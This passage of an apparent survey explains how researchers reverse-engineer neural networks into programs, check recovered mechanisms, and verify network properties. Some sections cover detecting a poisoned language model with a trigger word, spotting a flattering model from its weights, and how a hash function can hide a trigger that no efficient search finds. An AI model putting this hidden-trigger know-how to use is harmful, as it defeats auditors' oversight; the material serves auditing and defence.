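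Counting passes would not have reliably identified the hop, because a model with sixteen passes mostly made one hop per pass, while a model with four made several in each. Even within one pass, activations from different layers may not be comparable. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied two decoding methods to Huginn, a larger looped language model. The first method gave numbers for one block and general words for an earlier block. The second gave meaningless words for the later block and numbers for the earlier one. An analyst therefore has to group activations by layer as well as by program position, and can't assume that the pass number gives the position.

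## Turning trained networks back into readable programs

Most of the networks in the previous section ran a program supplied in their input. A network trained on a single task, such as sorting, has only a fixed procedure in its weights, so an analyst who wants a readable program has to write it in a language the network doesn't use. For transformers the natural choice is RASP, because its operations correspond to what the layers compute. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) built a tool that rewrites a trained transformer as a RASP program and then shortens the program to a few lines.

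### Multiplying out the layers

Their dialect of RASP has four main operations. "Select" scores every pair of tokens. "Aggregate" turns the scores into proportions and uses them to take a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Together, these two operations function as an attention head. An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately, like an MLP layer. "Project" turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

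The residual stream starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. An attention head scores two tokens by multiplying two such sums, so the tool can multiply out the brackets:

(token₁ + position₁) · (token₂ + position₂) = token₁·token₂ + token₁·position₂ + position₁·token₂ + position₁·position₂

Each product also includes the head's weights. The four terms become four separate selects, each with its own table of scores, for instance from every token to every other token. The tool does the same in later layers, giving each path through the network its own variable. These variables hold shares of tokens or positions, which a person can read, instead of unlabelled activations. This partly solves Olah's problem of finding the variables, because where each variable came from determines what it stands for. The method fails at an MLP layer unless the tool can find a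 simple known function that does the same job.

Transformers like GPT-2 also rescale the stream before each layer by dividing it by its own spread, a step called layer normalization. The spread changes with the input, so the tool replaces it with a constant. The translation is exact if this doesn't change the network's behaviour, but the method fails if the behaviour changes a lot.

The exact translation of a network with one layer of four heads has 56 lines, but with four such layers it has 16,201,616, far too many to read. The tool finds the lines that matter with causal interventions, replacing what passes along a connection with a constant and measuring how much the output changes. It tests all connections at once, using adjustable gates and a penalty for every gate that stays open. It starts with coarse connections that each stand for many lines, to avoid writing out all 16 million.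 Huang and colleagues trained both networks to name the most frequent letter in a text, and the tool reduced both to equivalent three-line programs that count the letters and pick the most common.

Finally, the tool tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with named ones from a small library, such as "the previous position". A decompilation counts as successful if the program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of test inputs. For a task with a long answer, every token has to match.

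### A sorting program in five lines

The network for sorting has one layer with one head. Given the list 10, 15, 4, 9 and a separator, it should write 4, 9, 10, 15 and a stop marker. The tool recovered this program:

```
1. s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=(a))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
4. logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
5. prediction = softmax(logits1)
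```

Line 1 compares the current token, q, with each token so far, k, and looks up the pair's score in table (a). The scores are highest when k is slightly larger than q. Line 2 turns these scores into proportions, so a1 contains mostly the next larger number in the list and smaller amounts of the others. Line 3 keeps only the largest entry in this mixture. Line 4 uses the result unchanged as scores for the next token, and line 5 turns those scores into probabilities.

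| Current token | What line 2 mostly collects | Output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | the smallest number, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | an even spread, since nothing is larger | stop |

This explains how the network sorts and how it determines when to stop. But the code is less readable than it looks. Table (a) has a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers, and a person has to view it as a heat map to see the pattern. Line 3 is still the network's own MLP layer. Huang and colleagues examined sample inputs and outputs to work out that this layer sharpens the mixture, much as an analyst would test an unknown handler. Across all the published programs, the tool could replace only 34% of the selects, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations with named ones. The final sorting program also gives a different output from the network on about one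 list in ten.

A program for checking nested brackets is easier to understand completely. The letter a opens a bracket, b closes one, and brackets may be at most four deep. At each point the network has to list the symbols that could come next. Its program first averages all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of a, b and the start marker. Because the start marker occurs exactly once, its share tells the network how much one token counts for. The program then applies these rules:

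- a may come next if share(a) − share(b) < 4 · share(start)
- b may come next if share(a) > share(b)
- the string may end if share(a) = share(b)

After three opening brackets, the shares are 3/4, 0 and 1/4. Since 3/4 is less than 4 · 1/4, a fourth bracket may open. After four, the shares are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. Since 4/5 is not less than 4 · 1/5, a fifth bracket may not open.

These rules use only totals, not order. The string ba closes a bracket before opening one, but its shares are equal, so the program allows the string to end. The network was trained only on valid strings, so it never saw one like this. An auditor could run the network on ba to find out whether it makes the same mistake, a test that would be hard to think of without the program.

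### Longer inputs and decompilation

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They expected to recover short programs only from networks that still worked on the longer inputs, because earlier research had linked this ability to the existence of a short RASP program for the task.

The results for the 11 algorithmic tasks fit this exactly. Eight tasks had a network that handled longer inputs, and the tool decompiled a network for each. It failed on the other three: binary addition, parity, and copying strings with repeated symbols. The other 17 tasks were simple formal languages like the bracket language. Networks for 14 of them handled longer inputs, and the tool decompiled nine of those 14. The other five networks depended on the layer normalization that the tool replaces with constants.

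The match is looser when the same network is trained ten times from different random starting points:

| Task | Handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no token repeated | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no pair of tokens repeated | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards, no token repeated | 8 | 9 | 4 |
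| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The tool may have failed because it had to imitate networks' erratic behaviour on inputs they couldn't handle. Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens and failed on longer ones. When they compared program and network only on the shorter inputs, three became decompilable. The other three didn't, so their mechanisms are convoluted even where their answers are right. This is inconvenient for auditors, who most need to understand networks that work in testing but fail elsewhere.

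Each of these networks is small and does one task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, though parts of one might be. They point out that their program for copying without repeats is an induction head, which also occurs in language models.

### Recurrent networks, discrete transformers and Tracr

Decompilation is easier if the network has few possible states. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a list of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that converts hidden states into whole numbers. This turns the network into a finite-state machine, a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. MIPS then searches for a formula that reproduces the table and writes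 it as Python.

A network that tracks parity, for example, needs only two states:

| State | Next bit | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula is "state xor bit". Syntia and Xyntia also search for formulas, but they work from samples and can miss a rare exception. Here the table lists every case, so a formula that fits it is correct for the whole machine. The remaining risk is in the conversion to whole numbers. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4, which wrote programs without starting from a network, solved 30.

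Another option is to train a network that is easy to convert, as Friedman, Wettig and Chen did in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). Huang and colleagues explain that such networks use discrete values and attention weights, and keep each head's output separate instead of adding it to a shared stream. The finished network can then be converted directly into code. An auditor can ask a developer to build a network this way, but can't apply the method to an existing ordinary network.

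Neither approach provides a large collection of networks whose programs are already known. The Tracr compiler does, because it works in the opposite direction, compiling RASP programs into transformers. Its developers built it so that researchers could test whether an interpretability method finds the mechanism they put in.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to create training data for a decompiler. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled each one, and trained a transformer to predict the program from the weights. They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways:

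| | Identical to the original | Runs without errors | Same outputs as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompiler sees the correct beginning at each step | 30% | 60% | 41% |
| Decompiler sees only its own output | 26% | 91% | 73% |

The paper's summary combines the best figures, "more than 30%" identical and "more than 70%" equivalent, but they come from different tests. Only the second row describes real use, because an analyst doesn't have the correct beginning.

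Equivalence is the more useful measure. In one case the original program took the absolute value of a variable, while the recovered one replaced negative values with zero. The programs always gave the same result because the variable was a count and so was never negative. Some of the test programs probably also appeared in training, since the same generator produced the training and test programs, and about 5% of a sample of 10,000 programs were duplicates.

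The decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. Thurnherr and Riesen also stress that Tracr's weights are mostly zeros, while ordinary training produces dense, unstructured weights. Their result is therefore closer to recovering a program from a known compiler's output than to recovering one from a trained network.

### Language models that read weights

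General-purpose language models can now do some of this without special training. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small networks directly, including one that plays the video game Breakout, and tell what a network does from its weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to turn Astra's Breakout network back into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network.

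Both succeeded within about six minutes. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two of the network's units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. But this network is much closer to Tracr's output than to a trained network, because only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero and its decision units act as on-off switches.

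Trained networks were much harder. Goworek and colleagues trained one to play Whac-A-Mole, where the player has to stand on a mole and choose "do nothing" to hit it. From the raw weights, without tools, Astra correctly named the game and found its nine holes, but wrongly described stepping on a mole as enough to hit it. The input layer's weights show the holes' positions, which a person can also see in a simple heat map, but they don't show what each action does.

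The same team tested Astra on pairs of small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poison had been present throughout training, but in only seven of ten when it was added through extra training at the end. It never found the trigger or described what the model would do.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, examined where such answers come from. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters as plain text. Opus recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of vehicle and animal pictures, and named the classes. Ahmed then rearranged one network's outputs so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus still grouped these four together, which it could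 only have learned from the weights. But it named them by the standard order of the classes, so it mistook automobile for deer. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong.

It also misidentified a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as one trained on animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Most of these results come from single runs, and following so many weights without a calculator may be impossible for anyone. Larger networks seem much harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that in the original MIT tests, Astra failed in all four attempts to spot a flattering language model from its weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs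 when it could inspect attention.

### How to check a recovered program

The programs Pushan recovered could be compared with the originals, both in their outputs and in their control-flow graphs. A trained network has no original program, so a program recovered from it can only be compared with the network itself. Comparing outputs is a start, but it can't distinguish between different procedures that give the same outputs, such as the two-neuron formula and Kinder's five lines.

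Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. The network must give the same answers as the algorithm, and its answers must change in the same way when someone changes an intermediate value. Suppose an analyst believes that a network adds three numbers by computing s = a + b and then s + c, and that certain activations hold s. The analyst runs the network on 4, 5, 7, saves those activations, and inserts them into a run on 1, 2, 3. If the explanation is right, s is now 9 and the answer is 9 + 3 = 12. If the activations hold b + c instead, the answer is 1 + 12 = 13. If they have no effect, the answer stays at 6.

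The usual score is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes a small network built by hand to implement a known algorithm. According to the paper, looking at the network's weights "provides no insight" into whether it implements the algorithm. The evidence that it does is that the two respond to interventions in the same way.

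Huang's programs have an advantage here over a RASP program that only gives the right outputs. Before the final simplifications, each variable corresponds to a path in the network, and interventions have shown that the removed paths hardly matter. But the reported score is based only on comparing final answers.

Researchers need networks with known mechanisms to test the checking methods. Tracr provides some, but their weights are unusually clean. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) created a more varied set. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. For each algorithm, they made 100 transformers with different designs and weights, using a technique that preserves the algorithm. A method that can't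 distinguish these algorithms has little chance of working on a network whose algorithm is unknown.

### One network, 45,543 explanations

Even a perfect score may not identify a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler operations, for example:

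- (x or y) and not (x and y)
- (x and not y) or (y and not x)

The network is small enough to try every subset of its neurons and connections. This search found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be. Both algorithms passed the swap test perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

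For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1 and a neuron computes x + y, its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible inputs. An analyst who counts everything above 0 as "true" will conclude that the neuron computes "or", while one who counts only 2 as "true" will conclude that it computes "and", and both descriptions fit every input.

Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one reading.

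*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that the swap test can become uninformative if the analyst may use any translation, however complicated, from activations to the algorithm's variables. Under fairly weak assumptions, every network then matches every algorithm. In the paper's experiments, even networks with random, untrained weights scored over 80%. The translation itself can do the computing that the analyst then attributes to the network. Allowing only linear translations, such as reading a value along one direction in the activations, prevents this, but it could miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form.

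Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their result, including that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and lets people control it. Software analysts already accept this. Specialization reduced three lines of Kinder's program to "slot 1 = 12", which is just as useful to someone who wants to know what the program does. The reply is convincing for exclusive-or, because all the explanations agree on the only four inputs. It is weaker for a network with too many inputs to test, because two explanations can agree on every tested input and disagree on a rare one, which may be the one the auditor is worried about.

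The experiments may also exaggerate the problem, because such a simple task puts few constraints on a network. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as they added operations, up to four, and then levelled off. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models has to show why.

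A stricter test could rule out some of the explanations by requiring each one to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments.

Huang's results give some reason for optimism. For 10 of the 21 decompiled networks examined, every successful pruning run led to the same program. This reproducibility is useful, but all the runs used the same language and library of operations. A tool with a different library might consistently find a different program.

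Sun and Toneva avoid choosing an explanation at all. They ask whether two networks work in the same way, and count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test this, they take network A and alter parts that don't affect its answers, which gives a variant with the same mechanism. They then check whether A's activations are more similar to the variant's than to those of network B, and repeat the comparison starting from B. If s is the number of times the variant is closer in n rounds of two comparisons, the score is

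congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0, so the networks work differently. If it is closer only half the time, s is n and the score is 1, because activation similarity can't distinguish the networks.

In the test set with six known algorithms, networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Sun and Toneva also compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

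With such a score, an auditor could interpret a small model and check whether a larger one does the task in the same way. But to create the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which components of each language model didn't belong to the circuit, so someone had to find the circuit first. They also measured similarity on only 200 sentences, so a larger model with an extra rule for some rare input could get the same score.

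## The Jane Street puzzle: solvers applied to a network's weights

A network with an extra rule for one rare input passes every test that omits it. The trading firm Jane Street built such a network by hand as a puzzle and published all its weights. It outputs 0 for almost every text. The puzzle gave one example, the input "vegetable dog" with the output 0, and suggested starting with the last two layers. Searching for a better input by small adjustments doesn't work, because the designers made sure that the adjustments don't show whether the search is getting closer. According to Jane Street, a university student named Alex solved the puzzle after several methods had failed.

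### What the last two layers check

Alex saw immediately that nobody had trained this network, because all its weights were whole numbers. The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons in three groups of 16. Each group receives the same 16 numbers from the earlier layers and compares them with 16 stored numbers, shifted by one from group to group. If v is a computed number and t is the stored number it belongs with, the last two layers calculate

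match = max(0, v − t − 1) − 2·max(0, v − t) + max(0, v − t + 1).

| v − t | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, v − t − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −2·max(0, v − t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| max(0, v − t + 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The result is 1 if the two whole numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all 16 numbers match. Another solver's write-up, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), gives the total for "vegetable dog" as −15, which a final max(0, z) would turn into the published 0.

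Alex therefore knew very early exactly what condition would change the output, but he did not know what the other 2,719 layers computed or which text would make them produce the stored numbers.

### From two million nodes to 20,000 variables

After hours of tracing connections by hand, Alex tried a solver. The function max(0, z) isn't linear, but it can be written as linear conditions with one extra whole-number variable that records whether z is negative. This turned the network into an integer linear program, a list of linear conditions on whole numbers. The solver ran for a long time without finishing.

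He then made the problem smaller. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the nodes only copied a value forward, so he removed them and joined their neighbours directly. If all the weights into a neuron were positive, its max(0, z) never changed the value, so he could fold the neuron into the next layer. He also merged neurons that had identical inputs. Repeating these steps cut the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, much as copy propagation had shortened Rolles's VMProtect code, but the solver still didn't finish.

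Next, Alex worked out the largest value each node could reach, one layer at a time. Many nodes had very narrow ranges, such as 0 to 1. This let him switch to a SAT solver, which works with variables that are either true or false. He used one variable for each value that each node could take, about 200,000 in all. After a day the solver had reduced them to 20,000, but it got no further.

### Recognising MD5

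Alex then reasoned that a SAT solver could probably have handled random weights, so the puzzle's designer must have chosen a function that is hard to run backwards. Yona recommends that reverse engineers use this kind of clue, which was available only because the network had an author.

A plot of the layer widths showed a pattern of length 48 that repeated 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and found that roughly all of them do. This was a loose clue, since the network computes MD5, which has 64 steps. He identified the function by running some texts through the network and checking the 16 numbers that reached the final comparison against the output of ordinary hash programs. Only MD5's output matched.

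The match failed for texts longer than 32 characters. To find out why, Alex recorded the value of each variable in an ordinary MD5 program and searched the network's blocks for neurons with the same values. The fault was in the first seven layers, which store the text's length in bits as four bytes. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, so the correct bytes are 128, 1, 0 and 0 (128 + 1·256 = 384), but the network stores 384, 0, 0 and 0. When later layers convert the 384 into eight bits, the lowest "bit" comes out as 130. Jane Street hadn't intended this bug, and it didn't help Alex find the input.

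The puzzle contained hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried all pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words. A longer list gave the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports that the whole solution takes about 1.2 seconds and doesn't need the earlier layers. That is true only for someone who already knows that the function is MD5 and has a good idea of the answer, since the program tried phrases from Sutton's essay first. The write-up also calls "bitter lesson" the only input that passes, which is almost certainly wrong. Printable texts of 31 characters outnumber MD5 hashes by a factor of more than 10²², so a huge number of other texts that nobody has identified should trigger the network too.

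The hacking-competition team hxp once used a version of MD5 with only 12 of its 64 steps, which the solver Z3 could invert trivially. This suggests that the obstacle for Alex was MD5 itself rather than its translation into a network.

### Four formulas from two units

Alex's first program treated every neuron as a choice between two cases, which is also how symbolic execution works on a network. A ReLU unit is a neuron that applies max(0, z). It is on if z is positive and off otherwise. Take a network with inputs x and y and two such units:

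output = max(0, x − y) + max(0, x + y − 2)

| First unit | Second unit | Conditions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ y and x + y ≤ 2 | 0 |
| on | off | x > y and x + y ≤ 2 | x − y |
| off | on | x ≤ y and x + y > 2 | x + y − 2 |
| on | on | x > y and x + y > 2 | 2x − 2 |

Each row is an activation pattern, a record of which units are on. Within one pattern, every unit is fixed as on or off, so the output is a single linear formula and the path condition is a short list of linear inequalities. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 2, and an auditor wants to know whether the output can exceed 2. The four formulas reach at most 0, 2, 2 and 2, which proves that it can't for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

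Each further unit can double the number of patterns, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Software analysts face the same exponential growth in the number of execution paths. Some patterns never occur: in the two-neuron version of Kinder's program, x − 1 can't be positive unless x is, which leaves three patterns out of four. But in larger networks, far too many usually remain to check one by one.

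Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by following only the pattern that a given picture produces. Their network had four layers of ten neurons and recognised handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. For each picture, they calculated the linear formula for the network's answer and ranked the 784 pixels by how much each contributed to it, all without a solver.

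They then made one pixel unknown, kept the others fixed, and used Z3 to look for a value that would change the answer without changing the activation pattern. All ten test pictures had at least one such pixel. In one case, turning one pixel black changed the answer from 3 to 8. When they checked the pixels in order of contribution, they had to try at most 21 before finding one that worked.

These results show that the network is fragile near ten pictures. They can't show that it is safe anywhere, because if Z3 had found nothing for a picture, it would still have left more than a billion other possible patterns unexamined. Software traces have the same limitation.

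### What current verifiers can prove

Newer tools, called verifiers, rule out many patterns at once by calculating bounds first. In the two-unit example, each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, so their sum is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the limit of 2, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases, with the first unit off or on. When the first unit is off, the output is at most 2, whether the second is on or off. When the first unit is on, the bound is still too loose, so the verifier splits again and gets x − y and 2x − 2, neither of which exceeds 2. The proof takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound can eliminate an enormous number of patterns.

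The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in both 2025 and 2026, uses this method, called branch and bound. Each problem in the competition gives a tool a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), covers seven tools and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers 13 tools. In the main track in 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

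These are some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Limits on the turn advice for given ranges of flight data | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a region around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to chosen pixels | 18 of 18 |
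| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the picture | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small changes to the picture | 123 of 200 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The transformers' designers had also removed the easy problems. They had replaced layer normalization with a simpler operation, but attention still contains operations that are harder to bound than max(0, z).

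The competition had no large language models. The sentence classifier comes closest, but it is a two-layer network that receives each sentence as a list of 30 numbers. A separate language model produces those numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that model. Someone also had to write each property in advance as a precise condition on numbers. An auditor who suspects that a model has an unknown bad behaviour has no such condition to give a verifier.

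A verifier can also be wrong. When it reports a violation, anyone can check by running the network on the input it found, but when it reports that a property holds, it usually gives no proof that others can check. In 2026, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks because no other tool found a counterexample. But the designers had removed pictures with known counterexamples, so these problems are a weak test of whether a proof is correct. ACT also gave wrong answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

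For now, the organisers include problems whose answers they know. One set, SoundnessBench, has counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient search, which changes an input in small steps that bring it closer to violating the property. In 2025 every problem in the set had a counterexample, so any claimed proof was probably the result of a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. The 2026 set mixed true and false properties. SuperSimple, a basic tool that relies on gradient search to find counterexamples, found none. Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45, in networks with up to 1.7 million parameters. So a verifier can find some rare inputs that ordinary testing would miss.

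### Listing behaviours without finding their triggers

Pushan found both outcomes of its hash program without finding the right input, because it replaced the hash with an unknown that could take any value. An auditor can do the same with the puzzle by cutting the network before its last two layers, treating the 16 numbers that arrive there as bytes that can take any value, and using a solver to check whether the output can be 1. The solver only has to find the 16 stored numbers. The auditor then knows that the network has a second behaviour and which hash triggers it. Alex reached the same point by reading the weights.

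No one seems to have tested this on a trained network, but judging from how the methods work, it is likely to be much less useful there. In Pushan's graph, each branch leads to code an analyst can read, such as a line that prints "Correct!". A network's branches are its activation patterns, which are too numerous to list and mostly don't correspond to behaviours anyone would name.

Cutting a network also loses too much information. If an auditor treats the activations just before a language model's last layer as unrestricted, the model appears able to produce almost any next token, so the auditor learns nothing new. The two-unit example has the same problem on a small scale. If we ignore that both units depend on the same x and y, outputs up to 4 seem possible, although the real maximum is 2.

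Verifiers use this kind of loose description to rule outputs out, because if the loosened network can't produce an output, the real one can't either. The network version of Pushan's method should therefore be better at ruling behaviours out than at listing the ones that remain. Listing is most likely to work in a case like the puzzle, where only a few values cross the cut and the layers after it make a simple comparison.

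### Conditions that are hard to trigger

Another set of competition problems shows why no verifier can be expected to work quickly on every network. The problems are built from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c" can all be true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can check this clause by computing max(0, b − a − c), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit per clause, and others that reject inputs between 0 and 1, the network can produce a certain output only if the clauses can all be true at once.

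Verifying even a network with one hidden layer is therefore NP-hard. A verifier that always finished in polynomial time could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which would prove that P equals NP. But NP-hardness describes the worst case and doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. In 2026, four of the tools settled all 100 problems in this set, which had up to 100 variables.

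Hash functions provide a stronger reason, because cryptographers design them so that finding an input for a given output is hard in nearly every case. MD5 is a weak example because people can construct two inputs with the same hash, though no one has a practical way to find an input for a hash that someone else has chosen. A designer could use a stronger function and replace the two English words with a long random text. If such functions can't be inverted efficiently, as cryptographers generally assume, a network can contain a condition that no efficient search is expected to trigger.

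This remains true even if the auditor has all the weights and completely understands the condition. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a hash function, but someone who can edit the weights could add one. The auditor could sometimes make the network safe without finding the trigger. In the puzzle, changing the last layer's offset from −15 to −16 would keep the output at 0 for "bitter lesson" and for all the other triggers, which nobody has found.

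## Instructions and handlers in large language models

Jane Street's designers put a well-known hash function into their network, which gave Alex something definite to recognise. A large language model learns from text, and its training doesn't require it to have an instruction set. Researchers have still found components that resemble those of an interpreter. Some activations select an operation, like opcodes, others record where to look something up, like pointers, and pieces of the weights each do a small job, like handlers. If the resemblance is close enough, an auditor could decode each component once and recognise it wherever the model uses it.

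### Task vectors as opcodes

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", it answers "light". Two teams found they could extract the task from the examples and reuse it. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the activations at the last arrow and inserted them at the arrow of a prompt without examples, such as "big →". The model then performed the same task on the new word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry the information about the task. Adding up these heads' outputs gives a function vector, which also works in ordinary text unlike the examples. To some extent, adding two function vectors makes the model perform a new, more complex task.

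In Kinder's terms, the vector would be the opcode and "big" the operand. The same vector gives different right answers for different words, so it can't simply contain the answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested twelve tasks on six models with seven to nine billion parameters, using

vector = average activation with examples − average activation without examples.

Vectors for the past tense gave the right answer 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Nadaf also used the models' own output step to translate the most successful vectors into tokens, and got fragments such as "deo" and "oman". These vectors therefore don't work by making a set of likely answers more probable. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector taken from prompts with one wording often worked on prompts with another. When the wording changed, accuracy stayed at 74% for antonyms but fell from 83% to 66% for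 Spanish translation.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because every wording contained a word that names the task, such as "antonym" or "capital", so the vector never had to supply the whole instruction. Nadaf also reports that vectors can work even when no intermediate layer contains a readable answer, but the comparison is uneven. Nadaf usually gives the model five tokens to produce the answer but checks the intermediate layers only for the next token.

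### Where task vectors fail

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors, task vectors and a third method on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that, in prompts without examples, function vectors worked on Qwen3 models but not on Gemma 3. Even on Qwen3, they mostly worked only when taken from the colon just before an answer.

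Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found a more specific failure. They combined tasks with their inverses, so that the model had to turn "a" into "A" but "B" into "b". These are the results for Llama-7B:

| Task | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with a task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper case to lower case | 100% | 99% |
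| Switch to the opposite case | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% |
| French to English | 82% | 70% |
| Translate in either direction | 54% | 35% |

With the vector for switching case, the model still found the right letter but couldn't choose the right case. Dong and colleagues explain this by treating the vector as a single example, with a blended input s and a blended output t. In a simplified transformer, learning from one example gives

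output = t · (s · input),

where s · input is a single number. Every output is therefore a multiple of t. If the vectors for "a" and "A" have to turn into each other, both must be multiples of t, so A = c·a and a = c·A for some number c. This means that c² = 1, which leaves only A = a or A = −a. The account predicts that task vectors can handle copying and tasks where the two sides are opposites, and they did reach 98% on copying letters and 73% on antonyms.

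The proof covers only the simplified transformer. The drop in translation accuracy is partly due to the task's difficulty, since accuracy also fell with ten examples. Still, switching case in Kinder's language would require a conditional jump, and a single task vector seems to specify one operation without the condition.

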